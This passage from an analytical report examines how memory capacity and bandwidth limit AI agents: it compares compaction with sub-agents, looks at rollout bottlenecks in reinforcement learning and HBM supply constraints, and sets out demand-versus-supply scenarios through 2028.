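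Suppose a task takes a million tokens in all, in calls like the median one that Zhu and colleagues recorded. The agent then writes about 197,000 tokens and reads the rest. The table compares three ways of doing this with Kimi K2.6, in a batch of 256 agents that each generate one token per step:

- One agent keeps everything in its context.
- One agent compacts whenever its context reaches 100,000 tokens. It writes a 5,000-token summary and restarts with 10,000 tokens, including its instructions.
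- Ten sub-agents work at the same time. Each starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, does a tenth of the work and writes a 2,000-token report.

| | Reading caches | Share of reading weights | Total traffic | Peak cache in HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 3,440 TB | 380 TB | 3,820 TB | 35 GB |
| Compaction | 580 TB | 490 TB | 1,070 TB | 3.7 GB |
| Ten sub-agents | 490 TB | 420 TB | 910 TB | 39 GB |

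Compaction cuts total traffic by a factor of 3.6 and peak memory by a factor of more than nine. It would stop saving traffic only if the information it loses made the agent do more than 3.6 times as much work.

Sub-agents save slightly more traffic but no memory capacity, because ten short caches take up as much memory as one long one. They also need at least as much bandwidth while they run. At 35 tokens per second each, the ten sub-agents together read about 735 GB of cache per second, compared with an average of about 610 GB for the single agent. They save traffic because they finish in about a tenth of the time. If cheaper runs lead people to launch more sub-agents, demand for memory could stay the same or grow.

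The result also depends on the model's cache size. If K2.6 had a cache as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, keeping the full history would cause about 470 TB of traffic and compaction about 510 TB, because reading the weights to write the summaries would add more traffic than the shorter context saved. As caches shrink, the case for compaction depends less on memory and more on accuracy.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

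The strongest reason to want a long context is that much of what people learn on the job is tacit, meaning they can do it but can't fully explain it. Epoch AI acknowledges that text summaries will lose a lot of this. The real coding sessions suggest the same problem, since summaries lost instructions about how to work far more often than instructions about what to build. Users had stated those instructions explicitly. Summaries would probably lose preferences even more often if the user never stated them and the agent had to infer them from a hundred corrections.

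Epoch AI suggests that models could lose less information by using idle time to study their recent work and write better notes, or by learning a KV cache that represents past experience more densely than text. Both methods would still use context, but much less than a complete record would.

Another approach is to store the experience in the model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a design from Google Research with a memory module that changes its own weights as the model reads. When the model reads something surprising, the module makes a small adjustment that links the new information to a key, and the model can later recall it by running the key through the module. The module stays the same size however much the model reads, but recall becomes less exact because new adjustments can overwrite old ones.

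A later design from the same researchers, Hope, updates different parts of the model at different rates to reduce this forgetting. In one test, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot much of the first language after the second was introduced. With three levels of updating, it retained nearly all of both. On a test of reasoning over facts scattered through 10 million tokens, a version of Hope trained for the task was more than 90 percent accurate. But ordinary attention was better at finding exact items, and the largest model trained from scratch with this design had only 1.3 billion weights.

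Updating weights also makes it harder to serve many agents together, because agents with different weights can't share one reading of them. A private copy of K2.6 would take 500 GB, as much as a cache of 14 million tokens. Generating each token would mean reading about 16 GB of weights, as much as a cache of about 455,000 tokens. For an agent with 100,000 tokens of context, the private copy would therefore require more memory and more reading than the cache. For one with 100 million tokens of experience, it would replace a 3.5 TB cache and cut reading more than 200-fold. Designs like Titans, which update only a small module, would need much less memory and reading. Each agent's share would also fall if many agents used the same update, such as a model that a company retrains each night on its own documents.

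## Memory limits in training agents on long tasks

Memory limits could also slow progress during training. Developers train agents for long tasks largely through reinforcement learning, and generating the rollouts takes up most of the training time. If memory limits slow decoding so much that each rollout takes hours, developers can fit fewer rounds of learning into a month.

### Why the slowest rollout sets the pace

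In each round, the model attempts a batch of tasks, typically with 8 to 16 rollouts per task. A grader, such as a test suite, scores each rollout. The training software then updates the weights to make the choices in above-average rollouts more likely, and the next round starts with the new weights.

*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that rollouts took 63 to 87 percent of the time in each round across three training runs at Moonshot AI. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 percent for a coding agent, even though rollouts had four times as many GPUs as the weight updates.

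Rollouts are slow because most of their time goes to decode, which memory bandwidth limits. During one stretch of coding rollouts, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that decode produced 3 percent of the tokens but took 74 percent of the time. The training update is much faster per token because it processes finished text in parallel, as prefill does.

In synchronous training, the update can't begin until every rollout has finished. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Heddle*, express the delay in a formula, simplified here:

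rollout stage = the largest value, over all rollouts, of (queueing + tokens × time per token + tool time)

Too little memory capacity makes rollouts queue for longer, and too little bandwidth makes each token take longer to generate. In one set of coding rollouts, the slowest took more than four times as long as the median. Rollouts at Moonshot ranged in length from a few hundred tokens to 96,000, and in two of three runs, the last 10 percent of rollouts to finish took up to half of the total time.

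Memory filled up in one of those runs, which trained Qwen2-VL-72B with 9,600 rollouts per round and an average output of 7,615 tokens. The model's cache takes as many bytes per token as Llama 3 70B's, so holding all the rollouts at full length would take about 24 TB, but the 128 GPUs had only about 8 TB left after the weights. In one round, the software suspended rollouts 13,686 times and later rebuilt their caches. The last 5 percent of rollouts to finish had started, on average, 42 percent of the way through the round. Groups of eight GPUs were idle 37 percent of the time on average, because some groups finished long before others. With a cache of 35 KB per token, like Kimi K2.6's, the same rollouts would need only 2.6 TB.

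Adding GPUs does little to speed up rollouts. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues raised the number of rollout GPUs from 16 to 24, rollout time fell by only 10 percent. The extra GPUs held more copies of the model, so each copy handled fewer rollouts but still had to read all its weights at every step. The researchers estimate that even with unlimited GPUs and one rollout per copy, rollouts would take 216 seconds and the update 164. Some of those 216 seconds are spent on tools, so memory does not account for all of them.

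### Waiting for tools

The share of time agents spend on tools varies as widely in research settings as in everyday use. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that running code and other tools took 54 to 73 percent of the time for every model tested. In the simulated business environments of *AutoForge* (2025), work on the model took six times as long as running the environment, though that figure includes weight updates.

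While one rollout waits for a slow tool, the GPUs can work on others. Simple training software instead reserves a place in the batch for each rollout until it ends, which leaves places idle during tool calls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VenusRL*, found that only 76.5 percent of the places were active on average. Running more rollouts fills the gaps but requires storing more caches, so waiting for tools can lead to a shortage of memory. In the *VenusRL* coding workload, the cache memory was almost always full and the hit rate collapsed, so the GPUs spent time rebuilding recently discarded caches. Offloading caches is also harder in training than in ordinary service, because training data fills much of the servers' DRAM, according to *DualPath*.

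The agent's tools also need memory because each rollout usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model's training needed millions of sandboxes at once. The sandboxes use ordinary DRAM, so faster or larger HBM would not reduce this need.

### Faster rollouts, with and without outdated data

*Seer* reduces the delay while keeping training synchronous. It divides each rollout into short chunks and keeps the caches in a pool that all the machines share. After each chunk, a rollout can move to whichever machine has room, without repeating prefill. *Seer* also runs one rollout per task early to estimate how long the others will be, and uses this to start the long ones sooner. Its speculative decoding takes guesses from other rollouts of the same task, which often contain similar passages.

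For Qwen2-VL-72B, the chunks alone raised throughput by 42 percent. Adding better scheduling brought the gain to 56 percent, and adding speculative decoding brought it to 104 percent. For Kimi K2, which was less constrained by memory, the gains were 16, 27 and 53 percent. These techniques don't change what the model learns from, because every rollout still comes from the latest weights.

Other systems also prioritize the rollouts that delay the rest. *Heddle* gives long rollouts more GPUs per copy of the model, which shortens the time per token. Its reported throughput is up to 2.5 times that of earlier systems. *VenusRL* prioritizes the groups of rollouts needed for the next update and tries to keep their caches in HBM. It trained 1.06 to 4.24 times as fast as two other systems, depending on the workload.

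Compaction can shorten training too, but the usual method gives the model more tokens to process. If a rollout of *N* tokens compacts whenever its context reaches *B* tokens, and keeps *r* of them each time, the model has to process an extra *N* × *r* / (*B* − *r*) tokens. Keeping half the context doubles the total, and keeping 90 percent raises it tenfold. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by deleting entries from the cache and leaving the rest in place. A coding agent trained this way reached its best score about three times as fast as one trained with full context, and the scores were comparable. In the paper's text-based games, however, compaction could hurt performance early in training. The models had only 4 billion weights, and most of the training runs were not repeated.

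A more radical solution is asynchronous training, which updates the weights without waiting for the slowest rollouts. DeepSeek now uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning. Once enough rollouts have finished, the software pauses the others, updates the weights, and resumes the paused rollouts from their saved caches. A long rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model.

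This has two side effects. Short rollouts finish first and dominate the early batches, so DeepSeek discards some short ones. Outdated weights also generate some of the text, so DeepSeek limits how much of that text it trains on and ignores the oldest tokens.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, tested how outdated rollouts affect the training of a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics. The older the rollouts they allowed, up to eight updates old, the slower the model learned early on. But asynchronous training also updates the model more often, and when the researchers discarded surplus rollouts, starting with the most outdated, it matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47 percent less GPU time. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trained a smaller model on rollouts about four updates old, and training remained stable through 6,000 updates. Moderately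 outdated data therefore seems tolerable, but these experiments mostly used mathematics problems, not tasks that take hours.

### A task that needs a million tokens in sequence

Suppose a task requires a million output tokens, each dependent on the ones before it. The table shows how many synchronous updates fit in a 30-day month at two generation speeds. The four hours of tool time and the 10 minutes for scoring and updating are illustrative.

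| | 50 tokens per second | 500 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate one rollout | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| Updates per month, generation only | 129 | 1,296 |
| With 10 minutes per round for scoring and updating | 125 | 996 |
| With 4 hours of tool time as well | 74 | 152 |

Generating text ten times as fast allows ten times as many training updates if nothing else takes time, but only about twice as many if each rollout also spends four hours on tools.

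Penaloza and colleagues trained for 200 to 500 updates. At 50 tokens per second, even 200 updates would take about seven weeks if tool use took no time. The 6,000 updates in *FlashREINFORCE* would take almost four years, or six months at 500 tokens per second. Both projects trained small models on much shorter tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how many updates a leading model would need.

With asynchronous training, a developer can make up to eight updates in the time one rollout takes, if no token may be more than eight updates old. That allows about 1,040 updates a month at 50 tokens per second, not counting time spent on tools. It also requires more memory capacity, because eight batches of rollouts have to be in progress at once. With 256 rollouts per batch and context compacted at 100,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's cache would take up to about 7 TB.

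Developers can also pay for faster generation, as with the premium services described earlier, but each rollout then costs more, and a training run needs many rollouts.

### Brown's argument that long runs slow research

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, extended this concern from training runs to research as a whole in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. If a model works on a task for three weeks, he argued, researchers need at least three weeks to evaluate it before they can improve on the result. They can run some experiments in parallel, but often need one result to decide what to try next. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines", the view that very advanced AI is still far off. At three weeks per experiment, a team could complete only 17 in a year if it ran them one after another.

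The problem has since become more pressing. Palazzolo reports in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that by July 2026 evaluations could take hours or days, and that Brown expected models to soon work for weeks or indefinitely.

Parallel experiments may help more than Brown suggested. DeepSeek trains several versions of a model separately, merges their weights, and starts the next round of training from the merged model. It reports that this improves performance further. Merging lets later training build on some of the parallel work, but it doesn't tell researchers sooner whether a new idea works on a three-week task.

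Another reply is that models can learn from short tasks and apply the skill to long ones. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to compact its own reasoning as it worked, using a training budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 40 percent with that budget to nearly 70 percent with 512,000 tokens. Earlier methods had usually stopped improving at three or four times the training length. *h1* (2025) also found that training on chains of simple arithmetic problems improved performance on competition mathematics.

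This is good evidence that training rollouts can be much shorter than the tasks the model will later do, at least in mathematics, where a summary can hold most of what matters. The evidence is less encouraging for agents. DeepSeek found that raising the context limit in training to a million tokens brought further gains on extremely long coding tasks, so the model had not learned everything useful for those tasks from training with shorter contexts.

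Developers can also reward partial progress, which Epoch AI suggests for tasks where success is rare. In Cui, Zhou and colleagues' *SWE-MILE* (2026), a coding agent earns credit for finding relevant files and fixing failing tests. For bug fixes, the test part of its score is

share of failing tests fixed − 0.1 if any working test breaks − 0.5 × share of working tests broken

The reward for each action is the resulting change in the score, so an agent gains nothing by breaking a test and then repairing it. Running the tests in a second sandbox while the agent continues working adds only about two seconds per rollout.

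*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to household and shopping simulations, where the software can detect when the agent completes a subgoal. Rewards for subgoals let a model learn more from each rollout, so it may need fewer rollouts. These rewards don't shorten a rollout, and they are hard to design for work such as choosing a research direction, where early progress is difficult to recognize.

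Brown's argument covers elapsed time from any cause, so only part of it concerns memory. If a three-week run divided its time like the one-hour coding task described earlier, it would still take more than 16 days with instant decode, mostly because of time spent on tools. Faster memory would help much more if the agent mostly wrote and reasoned. It would help very little in Brown's example of drug discovery, where researchers may have to wait years to learn whether a drug extends human life.

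## Forecasting memory supply against demand from agents

Smaller caches and shorter contexts let one server run more agents, but the number of agents the world can run also depends on how much memory chipmakers produce. Epoch AI expects demand for memory to outgrow supply soon, especially for long contexts. Whether it does by the end of 2028 depends on the growth rates of token demand, memory bandwidth, and the work agents do per unit of bandwidth.

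### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second from memory, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Computing power has grown more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year, which is the reverse of the trend behind the original memory wall.

Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. It inferred how NVIDIA's sales divided between the H100 and the H200, because the company reports them together. The growth rate ranges from 4.0 to 4.5, depending on assumptions about chip variants. The total includes chips that have shipped but aren't running yet. It also starts near zero in 2022, which makes early growth fast, so the rate may be hard to sustain.

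In 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM by value but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. They can still get more processors by outbidding phone makers for logic wafers, but there is little HBM left to take from other buyers, so more of it has to come from new production.

Memory also makes up a growing share of the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 percent of component spending in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent and logic stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Digital Today reports that Epoch AI's range for the 63 percent estimate is 60 to 67 percent if only memory costs are treated as uncertain, and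 54 to 73 percent on a broader calculation.

Memory's high share of the cost doesn't prove that it is the scarcest part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its HBM, as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. That bottleneck eased as the chipmaker TSMC expanded its packaging lines.

### Why HBM production is slow to expand

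HBM and the memory in phones are both DRAM, which manufacturers cut from round slices of silicon called wafers. But a given area of wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits when it is made into HBM instead of ordinary DRAM. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain most of the difference. An HBM stack has 8 or 12 layers of DRAM, and the vertical wires that carry data and power through them take up room that could hold memory cells. One of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM chips stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter, while its HBM3 stores 0.16, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area per bit.

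Stacking adds losses because one bad bond can ruin a stack. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of 8-layer stacks and 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work. These losses raise the ratio to about 2.1. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from faults in the DRAM chips themselves, which Patel and colleagues consider a bigger problem than stacking.

Using ordinary DRAM instead would provide more bits but far less bandwidth. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explains that memory connects along a processor's edges, where space is limited. An HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 TB per second through some 13 millimeters of edge. Ordinary DDR5 would deliver 64 to 128 GB per second through the same space, 20 to 40 times less. DDR5 can hold the caches of waiting agents,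 but active agents would run very slowly on it.

Dylan Patel expects little new memory output before late 2027 or 2028. He says memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for three or four years, then took another three to six months to start building once prices rose. A factory takes about two years to build, partly because its ventilation must replace all the air every three seconds to keep it clean enough.

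Until then, manufacturers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, though they need extra tools to make the vertical wires. This leaves less memory for phones and PCs. Dylan Patel believes an iPhone has 12 GB of memory. The wafer area needed for that would make 3 to 4 GB of HBM, enough for the cache of one Kimi K2.6 agent with 100,000 tokens of context. His firm projected that phone sales could fall from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

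### Prices, contracts and memory's share of spending

*Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) reports that DRAM prices had risen by more than 600 percent by February 2026, after stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in December. Dylan Patel put the increase closer to threefold, to about $12 per gigabyte. The higher figure may reflect spot prices, which buyers without contracts pay.

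SK Hynix had sold its output through 2027, expected the shortage to last until 2028, and planned to open a new factory in February 2027. In June, IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) also predicted that shortages in some parts of the market would last beyond 2027. It found that buyers were signing longer contracts and that manufacturers were deliberately limiting their expansion to keep prices up. If so, higher prices will increase supply less than they would in a more competitive market.

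Rents for AI hardware were still rising late in the year. In November, Tunguz (2026) reported in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that GPU rents at specialist cloud companies had risen 48 percent in a year. One of them, CoreWeave, was charging 30 to 50 percent more when leases came up for renewal. These rents cover the whole server, so the increases show that AI hardware is scarce but not that memory is the reason.

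Burch suspects that some of the demand is hoarding. According to Burch, OpenAI contracted for 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, although a 10-gigawatt data center project would need only about 3 million. But this compares a year of deliveries with a single project, and OpenAI may have been planning for more than one. Samsung and SK Hynix, which together made about 1.3 million wafers a month for all their customers, also could not supply 900,000 a month to OpenAI until about 2029.

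Estimates of memory's share of large cloud companies' capital spending also conflict, with some at half and others at 30 percent. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether memory would take 30 percent of these companies' 2026 capital spending, Dylan Patel answered "Yes", and soon afterward he said "a third". He gave one half as memory's share of the cost of an AI accelerator, not of capital spending.

The two figures are compatible. If accelerators take 60 percent of capital spending and memory is half their cost, memory in accelerators takes 30 percent, before counting the DRAM and flash in the rest of the data center. On spending of about $600 billion, that would be $180 billion. Memory makers would receive less because NVIDIA, as Dylan Patel noted, adds its own margin to the memory it resells.

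### Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's chips can produce

In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI asks how many output tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025 there were about 48,000 racks of them, with roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Using the timing formulas described earlier and requiring at least 35 tokens per second for each user, it gets these totals:

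| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | World output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

It then compares this supply with several measures of demand. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably including input. With eight input tokens for each output token, that would mean about 130 million output tokens per second. An outside estimate for all providers was about 5 billion tokens per second, again including input. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects supply for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year.

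A second approach estimates demand from software engineers' use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens each per working day. Some engineers at Apple could spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from K2.6. If the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The world's racks could easily supply that with short contexts, but might not be able to if each request had 128,000 tokens of context.

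Epoch AI attributes the long-context shortage mainly to memory, but its assumptions suggest that computing power is the limit. Epoch ignores caching between calls, so in its estimate a server must run prefill on all 128,000 input tokens to produce 1,000 output tokens. By its formulas, that prefill would take a rack about 60 milliseconds at full arithmetic speed, or 92 at the 65 percent efficiency Epoch measured. A rack could therefore produce at most about 11,000 output tokens per second, and 48,000 racks about 520 million, so prefill arithmetic alone can explain Epoch's estimate of 500 million.

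Memory bandwidth would allow more. As calculated earlier, a rack can serve about 790 agents with 128,000 tokens of context at 35 tokens per second each. Each rack could therefore generate about 28,000 tokens per second, and all the racks together about 1.3 billion, before any gain from speculative decoding.

Agents whose caches survive between calls can get close to this higher figure. In the sessions that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected, the median call had about four new input tokens for each output token, rather than 128. At that ratio, prefill would take about an eighth of the rack's arithmetic, and bandwidth would be the limit. Good caching therefore makes the shortage less severe but turns it into a shortage of memory. Both 500 million and 1.3 billion fall within the 20-fold range of the demand estimate, so we can't tell from them whether a shortage had already begun.

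### Counting agents' tokens

The best public data on agents' share of demand come from OpenRouter. The figures at the start of this report, 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people, are from August 10, 2026, and appear to be daily totals. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts October's total at 790 trillion tokens, nearly 25 times January's, so January averaged about 1 trillion a day. That matches the combined total for February 6, when agents overtook people and each used about half a trillion.

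Agents' lead over people in token use has grown since then. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that agents used about seven times as many tokens as people in the last week of September. According to EconoTimes, agents used 76 percent of October's total, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

OpenRouter infers whether each customer key is used by agents, humans or both from signals such as how often the key calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the world's AI traffic, according to an estimate by its chief operating officer cited in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). OpenRouter's customers may also differ from those who use Claude Code or ChatGPT directly.

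These totals overstate how much hardware agents need. According to OpenRouter, cached input made up almost 90 percent of agents' tokens in September, and output only about 1 percent, compared with about 12 percent for people. If agents used seven times as many tokens as people, people's requests produced about 1.7 times as much output as agents' did. Each token an agent writes requires reading a longer cache, so agents' share of memory traffic is higher than their share of output. But their memory traffic is probably well below seven times that of people.

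The cached share was only about 60 percent in January, so growth in total tokens also overstates growth in prefill. If agents' tokens grew tenfold while the uncached share fell from 40 to 10 percent, the tokens needing prefill grew only 2.5-fold.

Falling prices make the growth in token use harder to interpret. The average price per token fell 83 percent from early January to mid-November, while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). To forecast a shortage, we need to know how much use would have grown if prices had not changed. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1 percent. OpenRouter measured an elasticity of 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds a short-run value just above one across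 the market.

If the elasticity is between 1 and 1.2, the fall in price accounts for a 6- to 8-fold increase in use. The remaining growth is 5- to 8-fold in 45 weeks, or 7- to 10-fold a year. This supports Epoch AI's tenfold figure, though OpenRouter may have grown faster than the market. Other raw counts are higher. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years earlier, or growth of about 18-fold a year.

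### Efficiency as the opposing trend

Epoch AI's forecast assumes the model stays the same, but developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less hardware. DeepSeek cut its cache per token more than 50-fold from V3.2 to V4.1-Flash. Customers also switch to smaller models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers increasingly use cheap open models for easier tasks, and that OpenRouter volume going to Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August.

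Business spending gives a rough measure of the combined effect. In Tunguz's data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, customers used 85 times as many tokens in November 2026 as in January 2025 and spent 29 times as much on them. Spending per token therefore fell by a factor of about 1.8 a year. GPU rents rose 48 percent in the latest year, so if sellers' margins stayed the same, the hardware needed for each token fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

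Part of this gain can't be repeated. OpenRouter calculates that a million agent tokens cost about $0.51 at Claude Sonnet 5's prices when 87 percent of them are cached. At January's cached share of 60 percent, with the same output, they would cost about $1.00. Better caching has roughly halved the cost of agents' tokens in eight months, but with the cached share already near 90 percent, further increases would save less. Caching also uses memory capacity, and what it saves is mostly prefill arithmetic.

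Better algorithms and training data also let smaller models do more. Dylan Patel says OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is far better than GPT-4 but much cheaper to run, partly because it uses fewer weights for each token. The same H100 can therefore produce more and better tokens with GPT-5.4. This is an outside analyst's judgment, not a published specification.

Greater efficiency may not reduce demand for memory, however. Patel and colleagues argue that developers respond to each increase in HBM by building larger models with longer contexts, until memory is short again. Shrinking caches could have the same effect. The evidence so far is mixed. Context windows have stayed near a million tokens while caches shrank, but people are running far more agents.

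### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

A simple formula combines the three growth rates. If supply and demand are in balance at the end of 2026, then two years later:

demand / supply = (demand growth / (bandwidth growth × efficiency growth))²

Demand growth is the yearly increase in the tokens customers would buy at 2026 prices, and efficiency growth is the yearly increase in tokens per unit of bandwidth. Prices would actually change until demand matched supply. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.2, the price as a multiple of its 2026 level would be the ratio of demand to supply at 2026 prices, raised to the power 1/1.2.

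All three scenarios use tenfold demand growth:

- **Current trends:** Bandwidth keeps growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold.
- **Late factories:** Efficiency grows at the same rate, but bandwidth grows only 2.5-fold. That is roughly what would happen if HBM output doubled each year and a new generation, about 1.6 times as fast per stack, arrived every two years.
- **Gains absorbed:** Bandwidth grows 4.1-fold, but larger models and longer contexts use up all the gains in efficiency.

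| Scenario | Bandwidth growth | Efficiency growth | Demand / supply at 2026 prices | Price per token, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Late factories | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Gains absorbed | 4.1 | 1 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

In the last scenario, customers pay 4.4 times as much per token, but the tokens come from larger models with longer contexts, and some would consider that a bargain. In the first two scenarios, customers get the same quality as in 2026.

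The final ratio depends most on efficiency. It changes by a factor of more than 7 if efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year rather than staying constant, by a factor of 2.7 if bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold, and by a factor of 2 if demand grows 7-fold a year rather than 10-fold. If demand grows 10-fold a year, efficiency has to improve 2.4-fold a year to prevent a shortage if bandwidth keeps growing 4.1-fold, and 4-fold if bandwidth growth slows to 2.5-fold.

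Efficiency is also the least certain of the three rates. The estimate of 2.7 is based on one company's customers, includes the one-time gain from caching, and measures all hardware costs, not bandwidth alone. It is only slightly above the first threshold. If the true rate for bandwidth is 2 a year, the current-trends scenario ends with demand at 1.5 times supply instead of a small supply surplus.

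These scenarios assume that bandwidth limits output. If many agents lose their caches and have to repeat prefill, computing power becomes the limit. It grows more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year, so the required efficiency gain rises from 2.4-fold to 2.9-fold a year. GPU rents rose over the past year, but tokens became cheaper because each GPU produced more of them, so high rents don't mean that agents are getting more expensive. Nor can we tell from high rents which resource is scarce.

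### Dearer agents and the pace of the frontier

A shortage would first affect which tasks are worth giving to an agent. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* cites a KPMG survey in which 49 percent of business leaders had already scaled back agent projects because they cost more to run than they were worth. At 4.4 times the price, many routine jobs would go to smaller models or to people, while expensive work such as finding a flaw in a cryptographic standard would continue.

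Sellers can also ration agents without raising prices. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic cut usage limits at peak hours and offered incentives for use at quieter times. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in mid-2026 that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year, and probably not in 2027 either. A customer who can't get enough tokens will run fewer agents, but the shortage doesn't make the best available agent less capable.

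Progress at the frontier depends on how much hardware the leading developers reserve for research. A single training run may need only a small share of the world's supply. For example, 1,000 GB200 racks, about 2 percent of the 48,000 in Epoch AI's estimate, could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight days at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed. Training an agent would likely take longer, because rollouts in reinforcement learning spend most of their time in decode, which leaves arithmetic units idle. At 5 percent of peak speed, the same run would take about 64 days. Developers also run many experiments for each model they release, so their research needs much more hardware than a single training run.

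A memory shortage could slow progress at the frontier by making research more expensive. Dylan Patel estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic would need about 4 more gigawatts of data center capacity to serve $60 billion of extra revenue over ten months, assuming its research capacity didn't grow. When customers will pay more for every rack, each experiment costs the company more in lost sales. A large developer can accept that cost if it expects a better model to bring in more revenue later, but universities and smaller companies may not be able to.
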